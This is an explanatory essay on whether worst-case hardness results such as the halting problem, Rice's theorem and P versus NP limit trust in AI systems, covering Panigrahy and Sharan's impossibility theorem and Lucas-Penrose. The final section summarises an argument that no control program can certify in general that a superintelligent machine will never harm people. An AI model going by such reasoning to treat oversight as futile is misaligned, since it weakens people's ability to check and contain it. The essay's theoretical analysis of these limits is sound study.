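# Do worst-case hardness results limit how far real AI systems can be trusted?

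## What a worst-case hardness result says

A computational problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm for it, or every fast one, fails on at least some inputs. Failing can mean giving a wrong answer, giving no answer, or taking too long to be useful. In the best-known example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Some researchers apply such theorems to AI and conclude that nobody can build a system that is fully accurate, that comes with a certificate of safety, or that never hallucinates (states falsehoods as facts). Others accept the theorems but reject the conclusion because they think the proofs depend on inputs or programs that do not occur in real use.

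The two camps agree on the mathematics but disagree about what it implies. The implications depend on details of the theorems that one-line summaries tend to omit.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The text of a program is data, so one program can take another as its input. The halting problem is to decide, given the text of a program p and an input x, whether p eventually stops on x or runs for ever. Running p on x gives the answer only if p stops. If p is still running after an hour, we can't tell from that whether it is about to stop or will run for ever.

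Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns an answer, and always the right one. Then anyone can write this short program around it:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:      # run for ever
            pass
    else:
        return           # stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p, calls the tester to check whether p halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is given its own text, both of the tester's possible answers are wrong. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns True, `contrary` enters the endless loop, and if it returns False, `contrary` stops at once. No such tester can exist, so the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer on every input.

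This trick is called a diagonal construction, after the diagonal of a table with one row for every program and one column for every program's text. Each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. The call `halts(p, p)` reads the cells on the diagonal, and `contrary` does the opposite of what each one records. Its behaviour differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on. It therefore matches no row, even though the table was supposed to contain every program. More generally, a diagonal construction proves that a procedure fails by building an input that refers to the procedure and does the opposite of what it predicts.

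Each tester has its own counterexample, because `contrary` contains a copy of the tester it defeats. The proof also assumes that the tester always answers yes or no. If `halts` can also answer "don't know", and `contrary` is written to stop on that answer too, then `halts` can abstain on `contrary` without being wrong, and anyone who sees it abstain knows that `contrary` stops. Turing's theorem therefore rules out a tester that always answers yes or no and is always right, but not one that is never wrong and sometimes abstains.

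In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One example is whether a program sometimes outputs the administrator's password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being under a hundred lines long, or of how it runs, such as stopping within a thousand steps. Those two can be checked by counting the lines or running the thousand steps.

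The proof uses the halting problem. If a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs the password, we could use it to find out whether any program p stops on input x. We would give the checker a new program that runs p on x with p's output suppressed, then outputs the password. The new program outputs the password exactly when p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

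### The order of the quantifiers

Written out, Turing's theorem has this form:

> For every algorithm A, there is an input x on which A fails.

Although every algorithm for an undecidable problem fails on some input, there is no input on which every algorithm fails. For example, a given program either stops on a given input or does not. If the question is whether it stops, one of the two one-line algorithms "always answer yes" and "always answer no" is right, even if nobody knows which. The same is true of any finite list of cases, because an algorithm can store a table of the answers. So a theorem about the whole problem doesn't settle any particular question a user types in.

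A worst-case hardness result does not imply that most inputs are hard. The table argument shows that every tester fails on infinitely many inputs, because if one failed on only finitely many, its author could patch it with a table and have a perfect tester, which Turing proved impossible. But an infinite set of inputs can still be a vanishing share of the whole. There are infinitely many perfect squares, yet they make up 0.1% of the first million whole numbers and 0.001% of the first ten billion. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar result for halting. For one standard type of abstract machine, a quick test settles the halting question for a share of programs that tends to 100% as the programs grow.

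Rice's theorem is about a single checker that must handle every possible program, so a particular program may still be easy to analyze. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that adds two numbers and prints the sum will stop. Someone who needs a guarantee can also choose to write a program whose behavior can be proved.

### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with b bits of memory has $2^b$ possible states. If nothing outside interferes and no step is random, then within $2^b$ steps the computer either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A tester can find out which by running the program and watching for a stop or a repeated state, so the halting problem is, strictly speaking, decidable for every real computer.

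This is little help in practice, because one kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, which allows about $10^{2466}$ states, and waiting for a state to repeat could take that many steps.

The diagonal construction also limits how quickly a tester can decide whether p stops on x within t steps. Running p for t steps answers the question. If some tester could always answer it in far fewer steps, we could build `contrary` around that tester as before. `contrary` would get the prediction early enough to do the opposite, by stopping well before t if the prediction was "no" and running past t if it was "yes". The tester would then be wrong about `contrary`, so no correct tester can be much faster than running the program in every case. When t = $10^{30}$, t takes only 31 digits to write down, but for some programs the question takes something like $10^{30}$ steps to answer. For real machines, undecidability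 becomes a lower bound on running time, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

### NP-hardness, and whether P equals NP

Most claims about running time in the dispute over AI rest on an unproved assumption. Theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not anyone can find one quickly.

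In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

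A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. With n variables there are $2^n$ settings to try. In 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each joining three variables or their negations by "or". Tens of thousands of practical problems are equivalent to satisfiability, meaning that a fast algorithm for either one would yield a fast algorithm for the other. They include Fortnow's search for friends and planning a shortest tour through a list of cities.

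NP-hardness therefore compares problems, and does not by itself imply anything about how long any of them takes to solve. If P = NP, satisfiability has a fast algorithm. If P ≠ NP, then for every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem there are inputs on which it fails, which is the same order of quantifiers as in Turing's theorem.

As of early December 2026, whether P equals NP is an open question. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), but no one has proved it. The short argument that settled the halting problem does not carry over. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow explained that theorists know no way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general except by simulating them, and that simulation and diagonalization cannot settle the question.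 The reason is that such arguments would still hold if every program could also consult some extra source of answers, and theorists have constructed some sources that make P equal to NP and others that make the two differ.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that no polynomial-size, formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity defined on a square grid of numbers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that both proofs end with a diagonalization, after a difficult step that compresses the circuits. He raised his probability of P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not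 far". Fortnow knew of these proofs on 3 December and still did not expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by people or machines.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$, where the exponent grows a little more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found a similar method on 16 October without human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and all of these have lost its support. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of a lower bound on the time needed to find large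 groups of mutual friends.

The claimed refutation of ETH has so far changed nothing for anyone who needs to solve a formula. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it still tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input large enough for the algorithm to have an advantage.

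A proof settling P versus NP might turn out the same way. Vardi's editorial *On P, NP, and Computational Complexity* points out that $(10n)^{1000}$ is a polynomial. An algorithm with that running time would count as fast but need $10^{2000}$ steps on an input of size 10. Conversely, P ≠ NP is compatible with an algorithm that takes $n^{\log\log\log n}$ steps. That is not a polynomial, but with logarithms to base 2 the exponent is only about 2.1 when n is a million. Fortnow likewise allows that P ≠ NP could hold while satisfiability solvers and neural networks do well on the problems people care about. Industrial solvers already handle formulas with over a million variables.

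### Worst case, average case and generic case

Judging the difficulty of the inputs people care about requires measures other than the worst case. A toy problem shows how much the measures can differ. Each input is a string of n zeros and ones. If the string contains a 1, the answer is "yes", and reading through the string takes n steps. If the string is all zeros, the answer is the solution to the nth puzzle on a list of hard yes-or-no puzzles, and the best method for solving that puzzle takes $2^n$ steps. Each length has a different puzzle, so no finite table of answers can cover them all.

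Let n be 20. There are 1,048,576 strings, and one of them is hard.

Worst-case difficulty is the largest number of steps on any input of the given size, here 1,048,576 steps. Average-case difficulty, in its simplest form, is the mean number of steps when inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. If coin tosses produce the strings, the mean is 21 steps. Generic-case difficulty is the largest number of steps on the inputs that remain after excluding a set whose share of all inputs shrinks to zero as n grows. Here that set can be the string of zeros, which leaves a maximum of 20 steps.

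Two small changes to the problem move these numbers a long way.

| Toy problem at n = 20 | Worst case | Average case | Generic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss inputs, puzzle takes $2^n$ steps | 1,048,576 | 21 | 20 |
| Coin-toss inputs, puzzle takes $4^n$ steps | about 1.1 trillion | about 1,048,596 | 20 |
| Half of all inputs are the string of zeros, puzzle takes $2^n$ steps | 1,048,576 | about 524,298 | 1,048,576 |

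With the slower puzzle, a single string in a million raises the mean to a million steps, while the generic case stays the same. Theorists dislike how sensitive the plain mean is. Because $4^n$ is only the square of $2^n$, switching to a less efficient type of machine could turn an easy problem into a hard one. Leonid Levin's standard definition therefore averages a small power of the running time. By that measure the slower puzzle still counts as easy on average, but a puzzle that took $2^{n^2}$ steps would not.

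The last row matters most for AI. It has the same problem and algorithm as the first row, and only the distribution of inputs differs. "Easy on average" and "generically easy" have meaning only for a specified distribution. For a system in use, the relevant one is its workload, the distribution of inputs it actually receives.

Another advantage of generic-case complexity is that it applies to undecidable problems. Gilman and colleagues give the example of the Post Correspondence Problem. The input is a list of pairs of words, like dominoes with one word on the top half and one on the bottom. The problem is to decide whether one can lay copies of the dominoes in a row so that the top halves and the bottom halves spell the same text. No algorithm can do this for every list. But in any solution, one of the words on the first domino must be the beginning of the other, so if no domino in the list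 has that feature, the answer is "no". When the alphabet has two letters and the list has 20 dominoes with random words of up to 20 letters, this check leaves at most about one list in 2,500 unsettled. The procedure never gives a wrong answer, but it runs for ever on the unsettled lists, where Gilman and colleagues remark that "don't know" would be more informative.

It also never returns "yes", which limits its usefulness. The paper's procedure for 3-SAT is just as crude. It looks for the eight clauses that can be formed from the first three variables, each either negated or not. No assignment satisfies all eight, so a formula that contains them has no solution, and nearly every long random formula contains them. A formula that describes an airline's crew schedule is very unlikely to. A procedure can therefore solve nearly all inputs, counted equally, and still be useless for a particular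 workload.

Sometimes, though, the inputs that arise in practice are easier than the worst case. The simplex algorithm finds the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of dietary rules. Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time, and Khachiyan later found another method that takes polynomial time on every input. People kept using simplex because, as Gilman and colleagues put it, "the hard inputs never occur in practice."

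Nancy Lynch proved in 1975 that any decidable yes-or-no problem outside P has an infinite set of inputs on which every algorithm that never errs is slow, with finitely many exceptions for each algorithm. The same set is therefore hard for all such algorithms, apart from those exceptions, even though no single input is hard for all of them. But her construction works through a list of all possible algorithms, and in 2007 Gilman and colleagues knew of no practical way to produce such a set.

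### Four senses of "trustworthy"

People who argue over whether theorems limit trust in AI often mean different things by trust. A company might use an AI assistant to read programs its engineers submit and report whether each one will hang.

The assistant has *faultless accuracy* if it never gives a wrong answer, with abstention allowed. An assistant that abstains on everything therefore has faultless accuracy, though it is useless. Turing's theorem implies that an assistant that must handle every possible program will sometimes be wrong or sometimes fail to answer. If P ≠ NP, the same is true of any system that has to answer an NP-hard question in polynomial time.

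A system has a *low error rate* if it is seldom wrong on its workload. Worst-case theorems have almost no bearing on this, because they guarantee only that some inputs cause errors, and those inputs may make up any share of the workload, including none. Average-case and generic-case results are relevant if the distribution they assume resembles the real one.

*Robustness* means that the assistant holds up when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. An error rate of one in a million does not protect against an engineer who can find a failing input and submit it every day. A worst-case theorem guarantees that failures exist, which is more serious when someone is looking for them, but it doesn't establish how much effort it takes to find one. Cryptographers, by contrast, want hardness, but they need a code that is hard to break for nearly every key, so a proof that some keys are hard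 is of no use to them.

Finally, the assistant has *certifiability* if a separate procedure can establish that it has some desired property. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that does this for all programs, but leaves open whether one can do it for this assistant. Certifiability is also independent of how well the assistant performs, since it might never make a mistake in use even if no one could prove that beforehand.

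## The view that the limits bind: no system is accurate, trusted and human-level at once

A tester that may answer "don't know" escapes Turing's theorem, but it leaves some programs undecided. That matters more if people could have decided them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that for any AI system that never errs, there is a program the system cannot judge, although anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program always stops. This is probably the strongest formal argument that the classical limits bind AI. Turing made a similar point informally in a February 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

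### Three definitions

Panigrahy and Sharan, computer scientists at Google Research and the University of Southern California, consider systems that either solve a given instance of a task or abstain. Their theorem depends on how they define "accurate", "trusted" and "human-level".

They call a system *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. If the system is randomized, and so can answer the same question differently on different occasions, every answer it has a nonzero chance of giving must be right.

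A system is *trusted* by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, years of testing or both, and it may be false. People may also fail to trust an accurate system because they have no way to establish that it is accurate.

A system is a *human-level reasoner* if it can solve every instance of the task for which a human has a provably correct solution. "Can solve" means with any nonzero probability, so succeeding once in a billion attempts on each instance is enough, but a single such instance that the system never solves disqualifies it.

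The theorem rules out any system with all three properties. An earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), used "safe" instead of "accurate" and "AGI" instead of "human-level reasoning". The newer terms fit the mathematics better. A system that never makes a false claim about computer programs could still be unsafe in many ways.

### The proof

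Let A be the company assistant that reads engineers' programs and reports whether they will hang. It outputs "well-behaved" for a program that stops on every input, "not well-behaved" for one that doesn't, or "don't know". Suppose for now that A always finishes and gives the same output for the same program. The counterexample is again `contrary`, in the version that also stops when the tester outputs "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan call this version `Gödel_program`. It calls A on its own text, then runs for ever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops otherwise.

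An accurate A never outputs "well-behaved" here, because doing so would make that answer false. The program therefore stops. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to abstain.

An engineer who assumes that A is accurate can use the reasoning in that paragraph to prove that the program stops, a conclusion that A cannot output. She doesn't need to run A or know how it works.

In this short version she could even do without trust, because she could run the program and watch it stop. Trust only saves her the wait. It becomes indispensable in the full version, which also removes the two restrictions on A. If A sometimes ran for ever, the short program would run for ever too, without A having made any false claim. And if A were randomized, a single call would not reveal everything it might output. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore replace the call with a *trace*, which is a complete record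 of one run of A from start to finish. In Python-like form, their program is:

```
1  def Gödel_program(P, T):
2      if not is_trace_of_A_on(P, T):
3          return 0
4      elif output_of(T) == "well-behaved":
5          if accepts_input(P, (P, T)):
6              return "Not" + P(P, T)
7      else:
8          return 0
```

The inputs are the text of a program P and a supposed trace T of A's run on P. Line 2 checks the trace step by step against A's code. This check always ends, because a trace is a finite text. If T is fake, the program stops at line 3. Line 4 reads the output recorded at the end of the trace, and if that output is anything other than "well-behaved", the program stops at line 8. Line 5 checks that P accepts a pair such as (P, T) as input, which also takes finite time.

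That leaves line 6, which runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front. This is the only line where the program could run forever. But the program reaches line 6 only if A has output "well-behaved" for P, and if A is accurate, P then stops on every input, including (P, T). So if A is accurate, `Gödel_program` stops on every input.

Suppose A outputs "well-behaved" for `Gödel_program` itself, and let G be the trace of that run. When `Gödel_program` is run with its own text and G as inputs, it reaches line 6, because G is a genuine trace whose output is "well-behaved". There it has to run `Gödel_program` on the same two inputs and put "Not" in front of the result. Its output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which no text does. The program therefore calls itself forever and never produces an output, so A's output was wrong and A is not accurate.

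Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step without the condition of accuracy, as a proof that A can never output "well-behaved" for the program. That claim is slightly too strong, because an inaccurate system that outputs "well-behaved" for every program will do so for this one too. The contradiction arises only if the program stops, which accuracy guarantees. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes accuracy.

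Randomness doesn't help A either. If A had any chance of outputting "well-behaved", a trace of that run would exist and the same argument would apply. So A's chance of solving this instance is exactly zero. But the engineer who trusts A has a proof that covers infinitely many inputs, which she could not have got by running the program, however many times she ran it.

### Time limits, plans and harmful behavior

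For real machines, the more relevant question is whether a program stops within T steps on a given input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that calls A on its own text with the limit T. If A outputs "does not halt in given time limit", the program stops immediately. Otherwise, it runs forever.

This program can stop only after A outputs that it won't stop within T steps. If A is accurate, that output is true only when the program doesn't stop in time. So the program does not stop within T steps, whether or not A gives this output. Apart from the digits of T, the proof is the same length for T = 10 and T = $10^{30}$.

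A cannot give the same answer quickly, because the program would then have time to stop before the limit and make the answer wrong, just as `contrary` defeats a fast tester. The program uses only a small fixed number of steps, c, outside the call to A, so an accurate A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. After that many steps it can answer safely, because the program can no longer stop before the limit. For T = $10^{30}$, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 32,000 years.

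The same constructions yield counterexamples in two standard AI tasks. In planning, a system must find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal, or prove that none exist. If the states are those of a running program, the moves are its steps and the goal is to stop, then a plan exists exactly when the program stops. In graph reachability, a system must decide whether any route connects two points of a network. The time-limited program yields a network of size T, described by a short piece of code. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that no route exists, while A needs almost T steps. If A always finishes, perhaps because its operators cut it off after a fixed time, there are also solvable planning problems for which a person who trusts A can prove that a plan exists, but A can't output that answer.

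Panigrahy and Sharan conjectured in 2025 that the result also extends to every property that Rice's theorem covers, and they proved it in 2026. They apply it to programs that might enter a predefined "harmful" state. The new program calls A on its own text, enters a harmful state if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise does something harmless. An accurate A therefore can't output "harmless", so the program is harmless, and anyone who trusts A can prove it. The proof assumes that A always finishes and, because the program runs A, that A never enters a harmful state itself.

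The theorem provides a harmless program that an accurate A cannot approve, so A's failure is an abstention. By definition, an accurate A never approves a harmful program. A company that blocks whatever its checker can't clear would reject one harmless program.

### Systems that sometimes err

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a theorem about systems that make mistakes, as long as their answers are *calibrated*. They define this for programs that may themselves behave randomly. If A outputs "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program must halt with probability within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt". As before, A may always abstain. Their theorem is that for every calibrated system that always finishes, some program halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system abstains on it with certainty.

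The program repeatedly calls A on its own text and compares how often A outputs "halts" with how often a simulated fair coin lands heads. A statistical procedure for choosing between slot machines decides which rate is higher, with at most a 1% chance of error if the rates differ. The program then runs forever if A's rate is higher and stops if the coin's is.

| Probability p that A outputs "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration would require |
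|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

In the second row, the procedure compares two equal rates and usually runs forever without reaching a decision. The first three rows all contradict calibration, so a calibrated A never outputs "halts", and the program almost certainly halts.

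Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A abstains with probability 1, but their definition would allow A to output "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time, because the true probability of not halting is within 0.25 of that. A would still never give the right answer.

A more serious limitation is that their definition is much stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance, even if she is badly wrong about any one of those days. Panigrahy and Sharan apply their condition to each program separately. An ordinary program either halts on its input or doesn't, so for a program that halts, A must output "halts" either at least three-quarters of the time or never. A system that makes one confident mistake in a million programs fails the condition, however well its stated probabilities match the overall frequencies.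 The theorem therefore doesn't apply to systems valued for a low error rate.

### The premise in the engineer's proof

The engineer's proof assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, she can prove only that *if* A is accurate, then `Gödel_program` always stops. A could prove that too. So suppose A's designers let it give a fourth answer, "well-behaved if I am accurate".

The conditional answer works for the short version of the program. The program compares A's output with "well-behaved", finds that they differ, and stops. The conditional answer is true, and the engineer who trusts A can drop the condition, so she is no worse off than if A had answered yes. But Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions allow only the three original answers, so A still doesn't count as having solved the problem.

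The escape isn't permanent, because someone can write a new program that runs for ever if A gives either the plain answer or the conditional one. If A gave the conditional answer, the program would run for ever even if all A's plain verdicts were right, so the answer would be false. A therefore has to withhold both answers, and the program stops. An engineer who trusts A's conditional answers as well as its plain ones can prove this, though her premise is now slightly stronger. If the designers added a fifth answer with a longer condition, the same thing would happen again.

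Even so, the conditional answer shows how A and the engineer differ. Both can do the reasoning, but the engineer has a premise that A can't use. Suppose A searches for proofs from a fixed list of axioms and outputs "well-behaved" whenever it finds a proof that a program always stops. If the axioms implied that A was accurate, A would eventually find the engineer's proof, output "well-behaved" for `Gödel_program`, and be wrong. So if A is accurate, its axioms don't imply that it is. The engineer's confidence must come from elsewhere, such as test results or stronger axioms. A second system given "A is accurate" as an additional axiom can easily solve A's counterexample.

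### Lucas and Penrose

Others have drawn much larger conclusions from the same mathematics. A formal theory consists of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal theory F with enough arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Roughly, the sentence is "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved it, F would have proved a falsehood, so F doesn't prove it, and it is true.

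The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes the idea that minds are machines. He said that for any consistent machine proposed as a model of the mind, there is a sentence that it can't produce as true, "but which we can see to be true". The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that such arguments fail.

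The standard objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's result shows only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A person who wants to outdo F must therefore know that F is consistent, and people can't always tell. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, explains that Lucas's argument requires an extraordinary ability, because someone who could always recognize consistency could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program runs forever, she would add the statement "this program never stops" to a weak theory of arithmetic and judge whether the enlarged theory is consistent. If the statement is false, the program stops after some number of steps, which the theory can verify, so the enlarged theory contradicts itself. If the statement is true, the enlarged theory is consistent.

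Raatikainen argues that, in practice, confidence in a theory's consistency varies by degree. People are certain that the weakest theories of arithmetic are consistent, and almost as certain about the usual stronger one. They may reasonably have doubts about the set theory on which many mathematicians rely, and more doubts about extensions of it with very large infinities. Intuition may not help at all in judging a complicated and unfamiliar theory.

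A later version of the argument starts from the reasoner's confidence in herself. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against the Gödelian argument in an appendix, quotes a passage that begins from "the assumption that I am F". If I am F, and I assume my own reasoning is sound, then F is sound and I can conclude that a suitable Gödel sentence is true. But this only shifts the assumption of soundness from F to the reasoner, and people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

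Panigrahy and Sharan discuss Lucas and Penrose but make a narrower claim. They consider one system at a time, and only people who already assume that it is accurate, rather than arguing that people can outdo every machine. Putnam's objection therefore doesn't refute their theorem, because the premise Lucas took for granted is one of its stated conditions.

Two other objections to Lucas also have less force here. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that if the mind is a formal system, it may be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. A company's assistant may be just as hard to understand, but the company has its code, and the proof assumes only that the code makes the assistant accurate. Raatikainen objects that a machine has no Gödel sentence of its own, because the same machine can correspond to different theories depending on how one reads its output. This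 matters less here because Panigrahy and Sharan fix the meaning of each output in advance.

But Putnam's question about what people are entitled to assume remains. Trust, as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, need not amount to knowledge. If the assistant outputs "well-behaved" for everything, an engineer who trusts it can follow the same steps and "prove" that `Gödel_program` always stops, when it doesn't. In the theorem, the system is accurate as well as trusted, so her conclusion is true. But her grounds for believing it are only as good as her grounds for trusting A, which for a large neural network are likely to be a record of tests. Tests cannot make her as sure of her conclusion as an ordinary mathematical proof would.

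Panigrahy and Sharan argue that retraining the system to handle its counterexample yields a new system, A′, for which someone can build a new `Gödel_program`. Lucas made the same argument in 1990, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Adding the Gödel sentence to a machine makes it "a different machine with a different Gödelian sentence all of its own." He argued that this holds even for a machine with a built-in method for generating infinitely many Gödel sentences.

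The reply is correct, and no amount of retraining produces a system without a counterexample. But retraining solves the instance that prompted it. As with Turing's theorem, each system has its own counterexamples, and the proof does not imply that any single program defeats both A and A′. The reply also omits a drawback of retraining, which is that people who trusted A have to decide whether to trust A′, and A's test record may not carry over to it.

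### Programs built around people

Suppose a program displays its own text to an engineer named Alice and waits for her verdict. If she types "well-behaved", it runs forever, and if she types anything else, it stops. If Alice never types a false verdict, she can't type "well-behaved", so the program stops, and any colleague who trusts her can prove it. Alice can follow the proof as well as anyone, but typing its conclusion would make that conclusion false.

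C. H. Whiteley made this point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can assert it without difficulty, but Lucas contradicts himself if he does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter later made a similar argument, and two other authors defended Lucas against him.

An accurate and trusted Alice is not a human-level reasoner by the standard applied to A, because her colleague can solve an instance that she can't. Real people avoid this result only because they make mistakes, and so aren't accurate.

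Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and prone to error. They say they aren't arguing that people are superior, only that people can solve some instances that the system can't. Such instances exist, but the separation is between whoever a program is built around and the onlookers who trust them, rather than between people and machines. Alice and her colleague can each solve the program built around the other, and a system with the premise that Alice is accurate could also solve hers.

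### Every instance

A single exception is enough to disqualify a system because Panigrahy and Sharan define a human-level reasoner as one that matches people on every instance. A system that solved every problem people can solve except its own `Gödel_program` would not meet the definition. They compare their definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Their definition requires the system only to equal people, but it allows no exceptions, while Bostrom's "virtually all" does.

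They defend the strictness with an analogy to chess. A supposedly human-level system that struggled with positions most players could easily solve would lack some part of human cognition. They note that current engines misjudge some positions that human experts find easy, and attribute this to the engines' narrow approach.

The chess analogy is weaker than it looks. Whether White can force a win from a given position doesn't depend on which engine analyzes it or what that engine outputs, so a wrong answer is evidence that the engine lacks some ability at chess. `Gödel_program` is different for each system, and whether it always stops depends on what that system outputs. A system can contain the full proof of the conditional statement and still be unable to give the answer, so its failure is not evidence of a missing ability in the way a chess error is.

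Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate the objection that their theorem concerns only the worst case. They accept that a system subject to it could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems were also about the worst case, but still identified what mathematics and computation can and can't do. They think it is important to know what no accurate human-level system can achieve, because so much money is going into such systems. They also speculate that general-purpose systems may come to make self-referential calls like those in the proofs.

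This is a good reason to want the theorem, and it does rule out a promise that a developer might make: a system that never errs, that its users trust never to err, and that can do every task of the kind its users can do. The proof leaves a slightly weaker promise open. Its constructions all contain a copy of the system or a checker for its traces, so an accurate system that its users trust might still match people on all the other programs those users write.

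## The view that safety cannot be certified in general, and the reply that particular programs can be

A company that can't have an accurate, trusted and human-level assistant might settle for a narrower assurance, in which someone other than the assistant certifies that it will never do serious harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can certify this for a superintelligent machine.

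### From halting to harm

They consider a machine whose program R takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world through its output. To contain the machine, a control program must block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a function `Harm(R, D)` that always finishes and is always right. Two lines of code are enough to show that no such function exists:

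```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    T(I)             # run any program T on any input I
    harm_humans()    # then do something harmful
```

T is a computation with no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody. The program reaches the harmful line only if T stops on I. `Harm(halt_harm, (T, I))` would therefore return True exactly when T stops on I, which would solve the halting problem.

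Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that, because the world is arbitrarily complex, a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. They also assume that it can perform at least one harmful operation. Checking the machine would then require a checker that works for all programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify software, for example in train scheduling, but hold that the techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change couldn't be restricted in this way. They also compare the task with finding "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they published, researchers knew the champions only for abstract machines with fewer than five internal states, and about 40 five-state machines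 remained unsolved. An AI system is vastly more complicated than any of these. The comparison is less discouraging now, because an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues also note that, despite undecidability, the problem can still be solved for a given size, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the size grows.

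They conclude that, at best, people will have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. They observe that people are rightly confident that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, even though billions of programs already run without any proof of this, but they doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. Iyad Rahwan, one of the six authors, was blunter in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, where he called the containment algorithm "unusable".

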